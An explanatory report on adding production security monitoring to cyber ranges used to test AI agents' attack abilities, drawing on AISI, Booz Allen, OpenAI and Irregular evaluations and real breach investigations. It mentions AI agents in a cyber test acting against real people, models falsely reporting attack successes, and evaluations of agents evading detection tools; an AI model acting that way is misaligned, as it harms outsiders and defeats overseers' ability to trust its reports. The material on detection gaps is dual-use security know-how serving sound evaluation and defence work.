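# Instrumenting cyber ranges with production detection and logging tools

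## How attack tests and security monitoring work

A cyber range is a simulated network of real operating systems and services that can be attacked safely. Most ranges exist to train people, and the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term by hands-on training and exercises. Organisations that test AI models instead give a model a goal and control of one machine in the range, then measure how far it gets through the network without human help.

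Companies monitor their networks with security tools that record activity and raise alerts when it looks malicious. Most of the ranges where evaluators have tested AI models had no such tools. Instrumenting a range means installing and configuring these tools so that an attack produces the kinds of records and alerts it would produce on a company's network.

### What happens in a run

Evaluators began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model searches a vulnerable server for a hidden string. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes why the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, moved from these tasks to cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag task usually has a few Linux containers on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other. A range mixes operating systems, uses firewalls to separate parts of the network, and can include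 machines that don't help the attacker progress. AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines on its own physical servers, which gives it control over the whole network. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 hosts on four subnets, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Many ranges imitate a company that runs Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a network's accounts, computers and permissions. The accounts and computers under one directory form a domain, and servers called domain controllers check the identity of anyone who logs on.

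The attacker is an AI agent, which consists of a language model and a program that runs the model's commands. The evaluator gives the agent a written goal and a starting machine, often one with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that includes security testing tools. The model writes a command, the program runs it on the starting machine and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes its next command. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget.

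Evaluators usually set that budget in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the budget covers everything the model reads and writes, including its intermediate reasoning, and runs on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens. No current model can hold that much text at once, so the program replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary that the model writes. An evaluator who wants the exact commands afterwards has to save them outside the model's working text.

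A success criterion is a result that the agent must achieve and the evaluator can verify. In AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, the agent had to recover the stored password hash of one administrator account (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. In The Last Ones, an agent can earn partial credit because the designers divided the attack into 32 steps.

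A run is one complete attempt by an agent to reach its goal. Evaluators repeat runs because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Some attempts end for reasons unrelated to the agent. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault stopped one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 attempts at Zero Energy, and AISI based its success rate on the other 11.

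Every run leaves a timestamped attacker-side log of the agent's commands and outputs, as well as changes on the machines, such as new files or accounts. If the range has sensors, they also record events. An event is one recorded action, such as a process starting or a user logging on. Telemetry is all the events and network records that the sensors collect, whether or not any of them raise an alert.

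The attacker-side log and the telemetry can be used to check each other. A model can report a success that it did not have. *The Offensive Frontier*, by the consultancy Booz Allen, scores its attack runs only from observed actions, network traffic, host logs and similar records. If no sensor recorded an action, only the attacker-side log can reveal it.

The security tools inside a range belong to the simulated company and are part of what the agent faces. They are separate from measures that protect people outside the range, such as the live monitoring of agents and tighter internet controls described in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI introduced those measures after agents in a cyber test acted against real people.

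### Four kinds of monitoring tool

Operating systems such as Windows and Linux can record logons, new accounts, process starts, changes to services and many other events. Each machine records only the events selected in its audit policy, which is a group of settings. Even a full log often contains little about what a program did after it started.

An **endpoint detection and response (EDR)** product places a small program, called an agent, on each computer. The product records behaviour in more detail than the standard logs, raises alerts, and can block a process or cut the computer off from the network. *Automating GOAD and Live Malware Labs*, by Palmer and Chen, describes a range where EDR agents collect events from the core of the operating system. These events cover processes, files, network activity and the registry, which is the Windows database of settings. EDR cannot directly monitor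 machines without the agent, which in most companies include printers, network equipment and some old servers. The vendor decides which details the product keeps.

An **intrusion detection system (IDS)** inspects network traffic for signs of attack. It can cover machines that cannot run an endpoint detection and response (EDR) agent, since it needs only a copy of their traffic. It misses traffic that does not pass its sensor, cannot read most of the content of encrypted connections, and does not record what happens inside a computer.

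**Security information and event management (SIEM).** A SIEM collects logs from many sources and applies detection rules to them. A detection rule specifies the conditions in telemetry that trigger an alert. Because the SIEM holds records from the whole network, a rule can combine a logon on one computer with a process start on another. The SIEM relies entirely on the data other tools send it.

Organisations use these tools together. For a range with several defending teams, Garside gave each team operating system telemetry, EDR, Windows event forwarding, Linux audit logs and network packet capture. This setup had more than 400 separate policies.

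Vendors commonly label their rules with entries from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of numbered attacker behaviours, called techniques, that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. The labels make products easier to compare, but a label is weak evidence that a rule will work. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites an analysis by Virkud and colleagues, who found that the rule sets of three vendors covered only about 48% to 55% of ATT&CK techniques. Two products that covered the same technique did not necessarily detect the same attacks.

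### From a logon to a response

An administrator might legitimately log on to a file server from a workstation using an administrator account. An intruder with that account's password could produce an almost identical record, which is why defenders collect these logon events.

The action happens between two machines at a specific time. If an AI agent had performed it, the attacker-side log would contain the command and the time.

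When someone logs on to the file server successfully, Windows can write event 4624 to the server's security log. The entry includes the account, the time, the type of logon and usually the workstation's address. The domain controller that checked the account can write its own records. If the file server's audit policy leaves out successful logons, Windows never creates event 4624, so nobody can recover it later.

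The next step is collection, in which a program on the file server reads the security log and selects the events to pass on. The logon is not collected if the program isn't installed on that server or if its settings exclude event 4624. The security log also has a maximum size, so on a busy server, new entries may overwrite the logon before the program reads it.

The program then forwards the event over the network to the SIEM. A firewall or the range's own isolation can block it. Palmer and Chen, whose agents report to a cloud service, warn that a lab with no outside connection would deliver no telemetry, so they open only the connections that the agents need. Some losses are harder to notice. Prinos and Brush worked with Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that includes EDR, and found that certain events appeared in a computer's local log but did not reliably reach Defender's central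 search service, so they also fetched the local logs from each Windows machine.

When an event arrives, the SIEM must translate it into its own field names, so that "account" means the same thing in a Windows log and a firewall log. *A game of nations*, SIEM vendor Elastic's write-up of the Locked Shields defence exercise, calls this step critical. If a translation error puts the account name in the wrong field, the SIEM still stores the event, but a rule that looks for administrator accounts will miss it.

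The detection rule comes next. It might raise an alert when an administrator account logs on to a server from a computer that administrators do not normally use. Alerting on every administrator logon would be useless, because administrators log on all day. Under the narrower rule, the example logon correctly produces no alert. A malicious logon would also produce no alert if the rule did not exist, if someone had switched it off, or if an exception from earlier tuning covered the computer it came from.

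When the condition is met, the SIEM raises an alert, a message listing the rule that matched, the machine and the account. In a company, the alert goes to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts, but analysts can still miss it. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study by Yang and colleagues in which SOC analysts received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, about 0.01% of which related to real attacks. A product may also merge a new alert into an older incident that an analyst has already closed.

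The last step is the response. An analyst might phone the administrator to ask about the logon, or an automatic function might disable the account within seconds. Speed can decide the outcome. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes an organisation that stopped an initial intrusion by containing it rapidly, although other attack paths stayed open. In a range without analysts or automatic response, an alert does not affect the attacker, but it is still a useful measurement.

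### Four possible outcomes

For each action in the attacker-side log, an evaluator can look for a matching event and a matching alert. The result falls into one of four categories.

| Outcome | Attacker-side log | Telemetry | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | The action took place | No matching event | None |
| Recorded without an alert | The action took place | Matching event | None |
| Alert raised | The action took place | Usually a matching event | At least one |
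| Blocked | The action failed or the session ended | Usually a record of the block | Usually at least one |

Matching attack steps to security records needs some tolerance in timing, because clocks differ between machines and events arrive late. Prinos and Brush matched attack steps to Defender's records from the same computer within a time window, allowing for both.

Whether an event went unrecorded or was recorded without an alert matters most after the run. If it was recorded, an evaluator can write a new rule and apply it to the old telemetry. Otherwise, the evaluator must change the sensors or the audit policy and run the attack again. Real investigations also depend on what was recorded. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) tested a federal organisation with a simulated attack, the defenders detected nothing throughout the first phase, and the organisation understood the full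 extent of the compromise only after it ran full diagnostics.

An event may appear in a computer's local log but never reach the SIEM, so an investigator with access to the computer can find it but an analyst using only the SIEM can't. Evaluators should decide in advance whether such an event counts as recorded, and state their choice.

To count an attack as blocked, the evaluator needs the security product's own record of the block. A failed command in the attacker-side log does not prove that the product intervened, since agents make mistakes and attacks fail for ordinary reasons. A block also prevents everything the agent would have done next. In Prinos and Brush's early trials, alerts left over from previous runs raised the risk scores of the lab machines, and Defender's automatic response began to contain accounts, isolate computers and stop the attacking tool, so several runs in a row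 produced almost no data. (Both researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the attacking tool.) Palmer and Chen avoid the problem by running their EDR in detect-only mode, which reports malicious activity without stopping it. The defenders at Locked Shields had to protect their systems, so they set their EDR to block attacks.

### What an alert count measures

Sensor coverage is the share of relevant actions that the sensors record or that the rules raise alerts on. Suppose an agent performs 50 actions in a run that a defender would want to know about. Under one configuration, the sensors record 20 of them (40%) and the rules raise alerts on 4 (8%). The evaluator then improves the audit policy, adds rules and repeats the same attack. Now the sensors record 45 actions (90%) and the rules raise alerts on 15 (30%), so the number of alerts has almost quadrupled although the attack is the same.

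Agents that behave differently can also leave the same number of alerts. At 30% alert coverage, an agent that performed only 13 relevant actions would leave about 4 alerts, as many as the agent with 50 actions left under the weaker configuration. The count depends on both the attacker and the configuration, so you can't tell from the count alone how much each contributed. Zero alerts may mean that the agent did very little or that the SIEM received nothing.

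Dividing the count by the coverage does not fully solve this. Coverage varies by technique, so two agents that take different routes through the same range face different coverage. Products also count differently. One may raise five alerts for a single action, while another merges five actions into one incident. Commercial EDR adds another difficulty because the vendor's automatic components act alongside the evaluator's settings. Prinos and Brush found that Defender's automatic behaviour varied during their evaluation.

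The agent's instructions also affect the alert count. AISI notes that its April 2026 tests did not penalize actions that would trigger alerts, so the scoring gave the model no incentive to limit them. The alert count from such a run depends on that choice by the evaluator, as well as on the model's abilities and the state of the sensors.

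## What AI evaluators monitor in their test networks

Few published tests of AI attackers include the number of alerts the attack triggered. Even the evaluators that had sensors in their test networks disclose little about which products and rules they used or what the rules detected.

### AISI's ranges

AISI planned early on to monitor its ranges. In his February 2025 talk, Ghanem said that capture-the-flag tasks rarely include good defensive monitoring, and that he would probably first want to check whether a model could avoid being caught by it. A range would therefore need defensive tools installed realistically enough to measure whether an agent triggers them. This was one reason AISI chose virtual machines. Its existing test software ran containers, which are isolated packages of software that share one operating system, and Ghanem expected that adding realistic network monitoring to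 them would be difficult.

He also thought that logs of an agent's actions could be useful beyond scoring, because they could teach defenders what such an attacker looks like on a network at a time when few had encountered one. He believed suitable ranges were scarce partly because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks.

AISI reported in April 2026 that its ranges still had neither active defenders nor defensive tooling, so it could not say for sure whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It also expected undefended ranges to become so easy for the most capable models that results would no longer distinguish between them. It announced work on ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

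The ranges were quickly becoming too easy. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI still described the networks as undefended but said it was adding active cyber defences.

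In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* stated that the ranges "currently lack" active defenders, defensive tooling and alert penalties. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), as updated on 12 August, lists the same omissions for the range The Last Ones. It adds that the range contains an intentional attack path, whereas an attacker on a real network has no guarantee that one exists.

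As of 25 November 2026, no title or summary in AISI's list of blog posts announced a monitored range. Help Net Security calls Zero Energy, AISI's newest range, "hardened", but hardening usually means removing vulnerabilities and tightening permissions, which engineers can do without installing detection tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), general security monitoring revealed the July 2026 incident, but that monitoring protected AISI's own research systems and was not part of a simulated company.

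### A test on AISI's own cloud platform

AISI has published one test in which agents attacked a monitored system, although the target was not a range. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, released in July 2026, describes how AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration errors in a staging copy of their research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. A staging copy is a separate installation where engineers test changes before applying them to the real system. This one held no real data, but its detection systems exactly mirrored those that protect the real platform. The agents therefore faced monitoring that an organisation relies on every day, which none of AISI's published ranges had included.

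The autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that such a researcher should not be able to read. Several models found serious flaws, which AISI has since fixed. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens.

AISI compared how two monitoring systems classified the autonomous agent's activity. A basic commercial alerting system classified none of it as a security event. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and has a lightweight sensor on the hosts, identified some of the aggressive behaviour as anomalous. It flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials (take on another identity's permissions) and unexpected traffic from the staging environment.

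The comparison shows that a commercial tool can miss everything an AI agent does during a serious intrusion while another tool in the same environment notices part of it, but not how often either would happen elsewhere. AISI does not name the products, list their rules or report how many alerts they raised, so another team cannot repeat the comparison.

The reason the basic system raised no alerts is also unknown. It may not have received the relevant events, it may have had no rule that matched them, or the agent's activity may have stayed below a rule's threshold. Someone choosing tools for a range would draw a different conclusion from each.

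AISI also doesn't say how much the advanced system missed. "Some of the aggressive behaviour" could mean most of the agent's actions or a handful of them. AISI built the autonomous agent with Inspect, its own evaluation framework, so it should have a log of the agent's actions. Matching that log against the alerts would give a figure for sensor coverage.

False alarms matter too, because a system that flagged all activity would also have flagged the agent. Staging environments usually have few users and little ordinary traffic, so unexpected traffic is easier to notice than on a busy network.

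### How Booz Allen scores attacks from sensor records

Booz Allen uses sensors mainly to confirm what a model achieved. In September 2026, the firm published the Cyber Weapon Index (CWI), a ranking of 18 models. By 28 October, the current ranking on the firm's web page, *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), covered 30 models.

The index is the average of two scores:

CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

The Vulnerability Research Score (VRS) measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled software without the source code. The Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS) measures how far a model gets through the seven stages of an attack on an Active Directory network, from gathering information about the network to controlling the domain. Booz Allen runs this test on each model with and without credentials. In the first ranking, Claude Mythos had a VRS of 74 and a KCAS of 86, which gave it an index of 80.

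Sensor records matter most for KCAS. Booz Allen checks each result against network traffic, host and security logs, domain controller data, intrusion-detection sensors and the transcript of the attacker's commands. If a model reports that it has logged on to a second server with an administrator's account, that server should have a logon event, the domain controller should have a record of checking the account, and the captured traffic should include a connection to the server from the machine the model was using. If all of these are missing, the model probably did not do what it reported.

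If a sensor fails, a real success could look like a false claim. Several sources reduce this risk, since one fault is unlikely to affect all of them. Booz Allen does not report how often the sources disagreed, which would have given readers some idea of how reliable they were.

The published formula for KCAS does not count IDS alerts. The score rises as the model advances, so a model that took over the domain while setting off hundreds of alerts could score as highly as one that set off none. Booz Allen describes a task that required stealth and reports that OpenAI's general model refused it, while a version tuned for cyber work carried it out. It does not report what the sensors recorded.

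In the October update, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks when Booz Allen lacked special access from the provider. A model that refuses leaves little network activity to record, so an evaluator can't judge the sensors or the model's skill from the nearly empty log.

Claude Opus 5 took first place in October. It gained full administrative control of the test network in every attempt, with and without credentials. How much this implies for real companies depends on the test network's defenses.

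### What "defended" can mean

Booz Allen calls the target a "live, defended Active Directory network". The firm's data sources show that the network had host logs and an IDS. The firm does not name any EDR or other detection product, or list the detection rules. It also does not say whether any tool could block the attacker or whether a person was watching the alerts.

"Defended" could therefore describe very different networks. In one, sensors record the attack for the evaluator and nothing reacts. In another, rules raise alerts that nobody reads. Neither setup makes the attack harder. In a third, EDR stops malicious programs and analysts isolate infected computers, which makes the network a much harder target.

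Booz Allen reports that about two-thirds of the first 18 models reliably gained initial access without credentials. The published description doesn't make clear whether the sensors only recorded events or an up-to-date EDR product was blocking attacks. In the first case, the figure mostly reflects weaknesses in the servers that the models attacked. In the second, it would be a serious warning for well-protected companies.

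Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities for AI developers, writes in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the systems in its FrontierCyber tests "retain their production defenses". This description also leaves open whether the systems log attacks. The tests ask models to compromise real software and devices, where a defence may be a feature that confines a faulty program and can stop an attack without recording it. The description also has exceptions, since one browser test of GPT-6 Astra ran with the browser's content sandbox disabled.

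An evaluator can remove most of this doubt in a few lines by stating the products and their versions, the enabled rules, whether the tools could block activity, and who or what responded to alerts. For example, Prinos and Brush name Microsoft Defender XDR as the product they used, so other researchers know which product they would need.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells products and services to defence, civil and national security customers, and in its report it urges such organisations to adopt AI-enabled defences. It says that its "counter-AI playbooks", which include deceiving the attacking model, cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own testing, but it does not give the number of runs or describe the test network. The ranking may still be accurate, but a firm that sells defences benefits when ordinary ones look inadequate, so readers have good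 reason to want the configuration of the network where so many models succeeded.

### Detection tools in the laboratories' tests

AI developers usually report cyber tests in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers 15 cyber range scenarios, and one of them, EDR Evasion, includes detection rules. If the agent triggers too many defensive measures at once, the scenario locks it out temporarily. Alerts can therefore hinder the agent, which they did not do in AISI's tests.

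GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking failed this scenario, and GPT-5.5 passed. OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times and counted a pass if the model succeeded at least once. Under this generous rule, models with very different success rates can get the same result. A model with a 5% chance of success in each trial would fail all 16 about 44% of the time (0.95^16) and pass the scenario about 56% of the time, so two models with exactly that ability could easily get different results.

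The change from fail to pass is thus weak evidence that GPT-5.5 copes better with detection tools. Results on another scenario, Firewall Evasion, also suggest caution, because GPT-5.3-Codex passed it, the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking failed, and GPT-5.5 passed. The numbers of successful trials and lock-outs would be more informative, but OpenAI published neither. OpenAI also does not specify in its short description of EDR Evasion whether it wrote the detection rules for the test or took them from a commercial product.

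Later results from the same scenario would help, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 no longer lists the cyber range in its overview of cyber evaluations. The overview lists capture-the-flag challenges and tests of finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities.

Irregular's Evasion tasks include avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools. Irregular reported average success rates of 54% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the rates were 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by five points between the two reports, more than the gap between the models in either report, so the scores are no basis for ranking these models. Irregular does not explain the change.

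The results do suggest that evading detection is harder for models than the other skills in the suite. GPT-6 Astra had a 100% success rate in the other two groups, network attacks and vulnerability research, so the 2 of the 22 tasks it never solved must both have been Evasion tasks. But without the names of the tools or a definition of success, a reader can't tell whether the failed attempts raised alerts or failed for some other reason.

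*Section 3*, an outside summary of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that external partners tested the model and judged it capable of autonomous attacks on small company networks with weak security, meaning no active defences, minimal monitoring and slow response. "Minimal monitoring" describes the companies that might be at risk, and does not establish that the partners' test networks had any sensors. OpenAI describes vulnerable networks in almost the same terms when it reports AISI's conclusions about GPT-5.5, and AISI's ranges had no defensive tooling.

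The table compares the sensors in these tests, what each evaluator has disclosed about them, and what happened to the alerts.

| Evaluator and test | Sensors | Configuration disclosed | Use of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI, The Last Ones | No defensive tooling | Network size and the lack of defences | None, and no penalty for actions that would trigger them |
| AISI, cloud staging test | A basic alerting system; a more advanced system with cloud scans and a host sensor | General type of each system | Described in words, without counts |
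| Booz Allen, Cyber Weapon Index | Network traffic, host logs, domain controller logs, IDS | Data sources, but no products or rules | Sensor records confirm progress; alerts do not lower the score |
| OpenAI, EDR Evasion | Detection rules, with no sensor named | A short description of the scenario | Too many triggers at once lock the agent out temporarily |
| Irregular, Evasion tasks | "Existing security and monitoring tools" | A description of the task group | Avoiding detection is part of the tasks; no alert counts |

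## How security tools are configured in organisations that were breached

An evaluator who adds security tools to a range has to decide how well they should work. If every computer has a working sensor and someone follows up every alert, the simulated company may be better protected than many real ones. Investigations of real breaches help the evaluator decide by showing which tools the victims had and what happened to the alerts. Red-team assessments, in which security experts attack an organisation's network with its permission, provide similar evidence.

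These investigations describe five conditions that let an intruder continue:

- The organisation does not have the tool.
- It has installed the tool on only some of its machines.
- It runs the tool in detect-only mode.
- Someone has switched off the tool or one of its rules, or a fault stops it from working.
- The tool works and raises an alert, but nobody reads the alert or acts on it.

An attack on a server without EDR may leave no trace, but an unread alert stays in the SIEM, where an evaluator can count it.

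### The attack on Ireland's health service

The Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public health services, had more than 70,000 computers and other devices in 2021. On 14 May of that year, criminals encrypted many of its systems with Conti ransomware. Many staff went back to pen and paper, and recovery took more than four months. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, the attacker had been in the network for eight weeks before encrypting the systems.

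The attack began when an employee opened a malicious Excel file on 18 March. The employee's computer had antivirus software, but it had gone more than a year without new signatures, the patterns that such software uses to recognise malicious programs. The software still produced a useful warning on 31 March, six weeks before the ransomware, when it detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups often use. It did not block them because it was running in monitor (detect-only) mode.

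The attacker reached the HSE's servers on 7 May. The antivirus software identified Cobalt Strike on six servers that day, according to HHS, the US health department. On 12 May, the HSE's security provider emailed its security team about alerts on two servers and asked for a full scan, which the HSE ran. The provider warned the team the next day that at least 16 systems had shown unhandled threats since 7 May. The security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. The attacker launched the ransomware at about 1 a.m. on 14 May.

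The HSE's staff read some of the alerts but treated them as faults on individual machines and never investigated whether there was an intrusion. PwC found that the HSE had no security monitoring that let staff effectively investigate alerts across its network. The HSE had about 15 people in cybersecurity roles, including two students. An evaluator who simulates a security team therefore has to specify what the team does after reading an alert, since scanning and restarting a machine may barely affect the attacker.

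Other organisations connected to the same network faced the same attacker that week. One hospital's antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on two systems but failed to quarantine the files. The hospital's security provider said the risk was low because the software had dealt with the threat, but the ransomware later ran at the hospital. Another hospital called in incident responders, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings, and it avoided the ransomware. It had also asked the HSE about two suspicious addresses belonging to HSE servers, but the HSE wrongly concluded that the activity came from the hospital.

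The Department of Health received an alert on 13 May, and its incident responders installed EDR on most of its systems. The EDR blocked the ransomware on the vast majority of them.

The comparison is unusually informative because the same attacker targeted the organisations in the same week. It suggests that how an organisation responded to an alert mattered more than whether it received one. But the comparison covers a few organisations that differed in other ways, and the Department of Health owed part of its success to a product it installed that day. PwC also relied on documents and interviews that it did not fully verify.

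### All five conditions in one network

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red-team assessment that a US critical infrastructure organisation requested. The assessment took about three months, and all five conditions occurred in the same network.

The organisation had never properly set up an IDS in the outer part of its network, where its public web servers were. It had EDR on Windows and Linux computers but none in an older part of the network, where the red team remained undetected throughout the assessment. It had also installed a web application firewall to protect a program with a known vulnerability, but the firewall was only in monitoring mode, so the vulnerability could still be exploited.

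EDR did stop the red team's first phishing attempt and raised an alert, but nobody read it.

In the fifth failure, the red team created new accounts and gave them administrator rights over the whole domain. The organisation had an alert for this action, but someone had disabled it. Staff then enabled the alert. When the red team repeated the action, the same product raised the alert, which appeared on the monitoring dashboard.

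This test was one of 13 actions that the red team chose to provoke a response, and the results varied widely. Endpoint protection deleted a well-known malicious file from a domain controller. When the team created local administrator accounts on a workstation and a server, an automatic policy soon removed their administrator rights, but no tool detected that the accounts had been created. The team saw no response when it used a domain administrator's account to run commands on several workstations and domain controllers. It could not see everything the defenders did, so it may have missed some responses.

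Automatic policies, which companies use to keep their computers consistent, are easy to overlook when building a range. Such a policy can undo part of an attack without any security product. A range with EDR and a SIEM but no such policies would be easier to attack in this respect.

The quality of the defence also varied within the organisation. The defenders found much of the red team's activity on Linux machines, partly by analysing records of network connections. They began looking after CISA warned them about the vulnerability that had let the team in. They failed to detect the team's activity on Windows machines.

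### Missed alerts in other CISA cases

Criminals or spies can exploit the same gaps. CISA, which helped to investigate, says intruders broke into a US federal agency on 11 July 2024 through a public server that handled map data. On 15 July, the agency's EDR product detected one of the intruders' tools on that server, but nobody noticed the alert. The intruders also reached a web server that had no endpoint protection. On 31 July, the EDR product flagged a suspicious file on a database server. This time the agency's security team isolated the server and began an investigation.

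The same product raised both alerts, 16 days apart, and the agency acted only on the later one. A realistic simulation of this agency's security team would read some alerts but not all.

CISA described a similar weakness in a 2024 advisory about a red-team test of a federal organisation, whose defenders missed much of the team's activity. The organisation's EDR products detected and quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the one that arrived by phishing, but checking EDR alerts was not always part of the defenders' daily work. System administrators also spent weeks investigating strange network behaviour without the security team knowing.

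When a faulty red-team program sent 8 GB of traffic in one afternoon, no tool in that network classified the traffic as unusual. The organisation kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, but the red team waited five months before telling the defenders about the test, so the logs from at least the first two months would have been gone by then.

Deploying more security tools does not necessarily help an organisation detect intrusions. When CISA (2023) tested a large critical infrastructure organisation that it considered mature in cybersecurity, the testers still moved between several of the organisation's sites. The security vendor Tripwire notes that the organisation missed this activity even though it had deployed defences such as intrusion detection, endpoint protection or event logging.

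In August 2026, CISA published a more direct comparison of two organisations it had tested, one in government services and one in the water sector. eWeek reports that at the first, the red team compromised four workstations and the EDR product raised alerts, but the defenders did not respond. The water organisation contained the initial intrusion rapidly. Breached.Company (2026), a security blog, writes that the red team used largely the same methods against both, and that the difference had almost nothing to do with the products the organisations had bought. The red team eventually gained control of the domain in both cases. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, likewise reports that CISA stressed processes and communication.

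### What 661 incidents add

Case studies show how defences fail but not how often. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report by the British security vendor Sophos, offers some figures from 661 incidents that Sophos handled between November 2024 and October 2025 in 70 countries and territories. The company's incident responders investigated 31% of them, and the other 69% came from customers who pay Sophos to monitor their networks. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees accounted for 84% of the cases.

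Sophos found unprotected systems in 29.35% of cases, or about 194 of the 661. The figure includes both organisations that had no protection and those that had left a few machines unprotected. Because it is a share of cases, not machines, it does not justify leaving 29% of the machines in a range without EDR.

Sophos ranks missing logs as more common than unprotected systems, which it found in 29% of cases, and less common than a lack of multifactor authentication (a second check when a user logs on), which it found in 59%. Missing logs therefore affected between 29% and 59% of cases.

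In most of those cases, the logs were unavailable. Problems with log retention doubled in a year, mainly because of firewalls that deleted records after seven days, or even 24 hours, by default. This made it harder to establish what attackers had done. Sophos confirmed that data had been stolen in 49.77% of ransomware cases and considered it possible in another 4%. Missing firewall logs contributed to most of the doubt.

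Copying these short retention periods into a range would not reproduce the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted less than a day, so even a firewall that deletes records after 24 hours would have records of the whole run when it ended. In the Sophos cases, attackers were in the network for a median of three days before anyone detected them. An evaluator studying the effect of lost logs has to delete the records deliberately.

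Many organisations have nobody reading alerts at night. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours. The median time from first access to an attempt on Active Directory was 3.4 hours. An intruder who gets in at 11 p.m. will usually have made that attempt before the first analyst arrives at 8 a.m. and sees an alert.

Attackers spent a median of two days in the networks Sophos monitored before they were detected, compared with five days in the incident-response cases. Continuous monitoring probably explains part of this gap, but Sophos sells that service and the two groups of customers may differ in other ways.

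### Why breach cases are not typical organisations

Organisations with weak defences are more likely to suffer a serious breach, so they are over-represented in breach data. The size of this effect can be large. Suppose that organisations with unprotected machines are three times as likely to appear in the Sophos data as other organisations. If *p* is their share of all organisations, their share of the cases is:

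3*p* / (3*p* + 1 − *p*)

Setting this equal to 29.35% gives a *p* of about 12%. If there were no difference in likelihood, *p* would be 29.35%. The 661 cases alone are not enough to choose between these values, because they do not include the organisations where nothing happened.

Some biases work in the other direction. An organisation without sensors may never discover an intrusion and so never call for help. Customers who pay for monitoring make up more than two-thirds of the sample, and they probably have better coverage than organisations that buy no security services. Sophos also excluded cases it could not clarify, which may have removed some of the victims with the fewest logs.

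Published reviews cover an even narrower selection of breached organisations. Sophos (2026) points out that legal risk discourages victims from publishing their security failures, which is why it combines anonymous cases. The HSE is a public body whose board commissioned its review, and few private companies have the same reasons to publish one.

Red-team assessments avoid part of the problem because they can include organisations that have not been breached. But organisations that ask for a test may take security more seriously than others, and CISA publishes the assessments it thinks others can learn from. The published tests also concern government bodies and critical infrastructure, so they are weak evidence about small manufacturers.

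Better evidence would come from a random sample of organisations, or from an insurer that inspected all its customers and recorded which of them later made a claim. Questionnaires are less reliable. Sophos found that some victims without working multifactor authentication believed they had switched it on, and companies could also be wrong about whether EDR runs on every server.

The available evidence indicates that all five conditions occur in real organisations, including large ones with specialist staff, and that several often occur together. How common each condition is among companies in general is unknown.

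### Are default settings representative?

The easiest way to configure a product is to keep the vendor's default settings. An evaluator might argue that this is also the most realistic choice, because many companies do the same.

There is some evidence that breached organisations leave default settings in place. More than half of the organisations in the Sophos data had 250 employees or fewer, and a company of that size may have nobody with time to adjust detection rules. The firewalls that deleted their logs after a week were often still using the default setting. CISA also found defaults in a larger organisation, where servers running Windows Server 2012 R2 still let ordinary users look up who had administrator rights. Using defaults in a cyber range also lets another team install the same version of a product and start from the same settings.

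However, several of the failures came from changes that organisations had made themselves. To support some old computers, staff at the organisation with the disabled alert had also switched off a default protection on a shared file system. The protection would have stopped an administrator of one machine from reading everyone's files. The red team used the exposed files to take over much of the network.

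Custom detection rules can be worse than the originals too. The federal organisation in CISA's 2024 advisory had its own rules for Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that records detailed events on Windows. CISA found that some rules matched the name of one program when they should have matched the behaviour, and some exceptions were far too broad. The security team could not correct them quickly because several groups shared responsibility for Sysmon.

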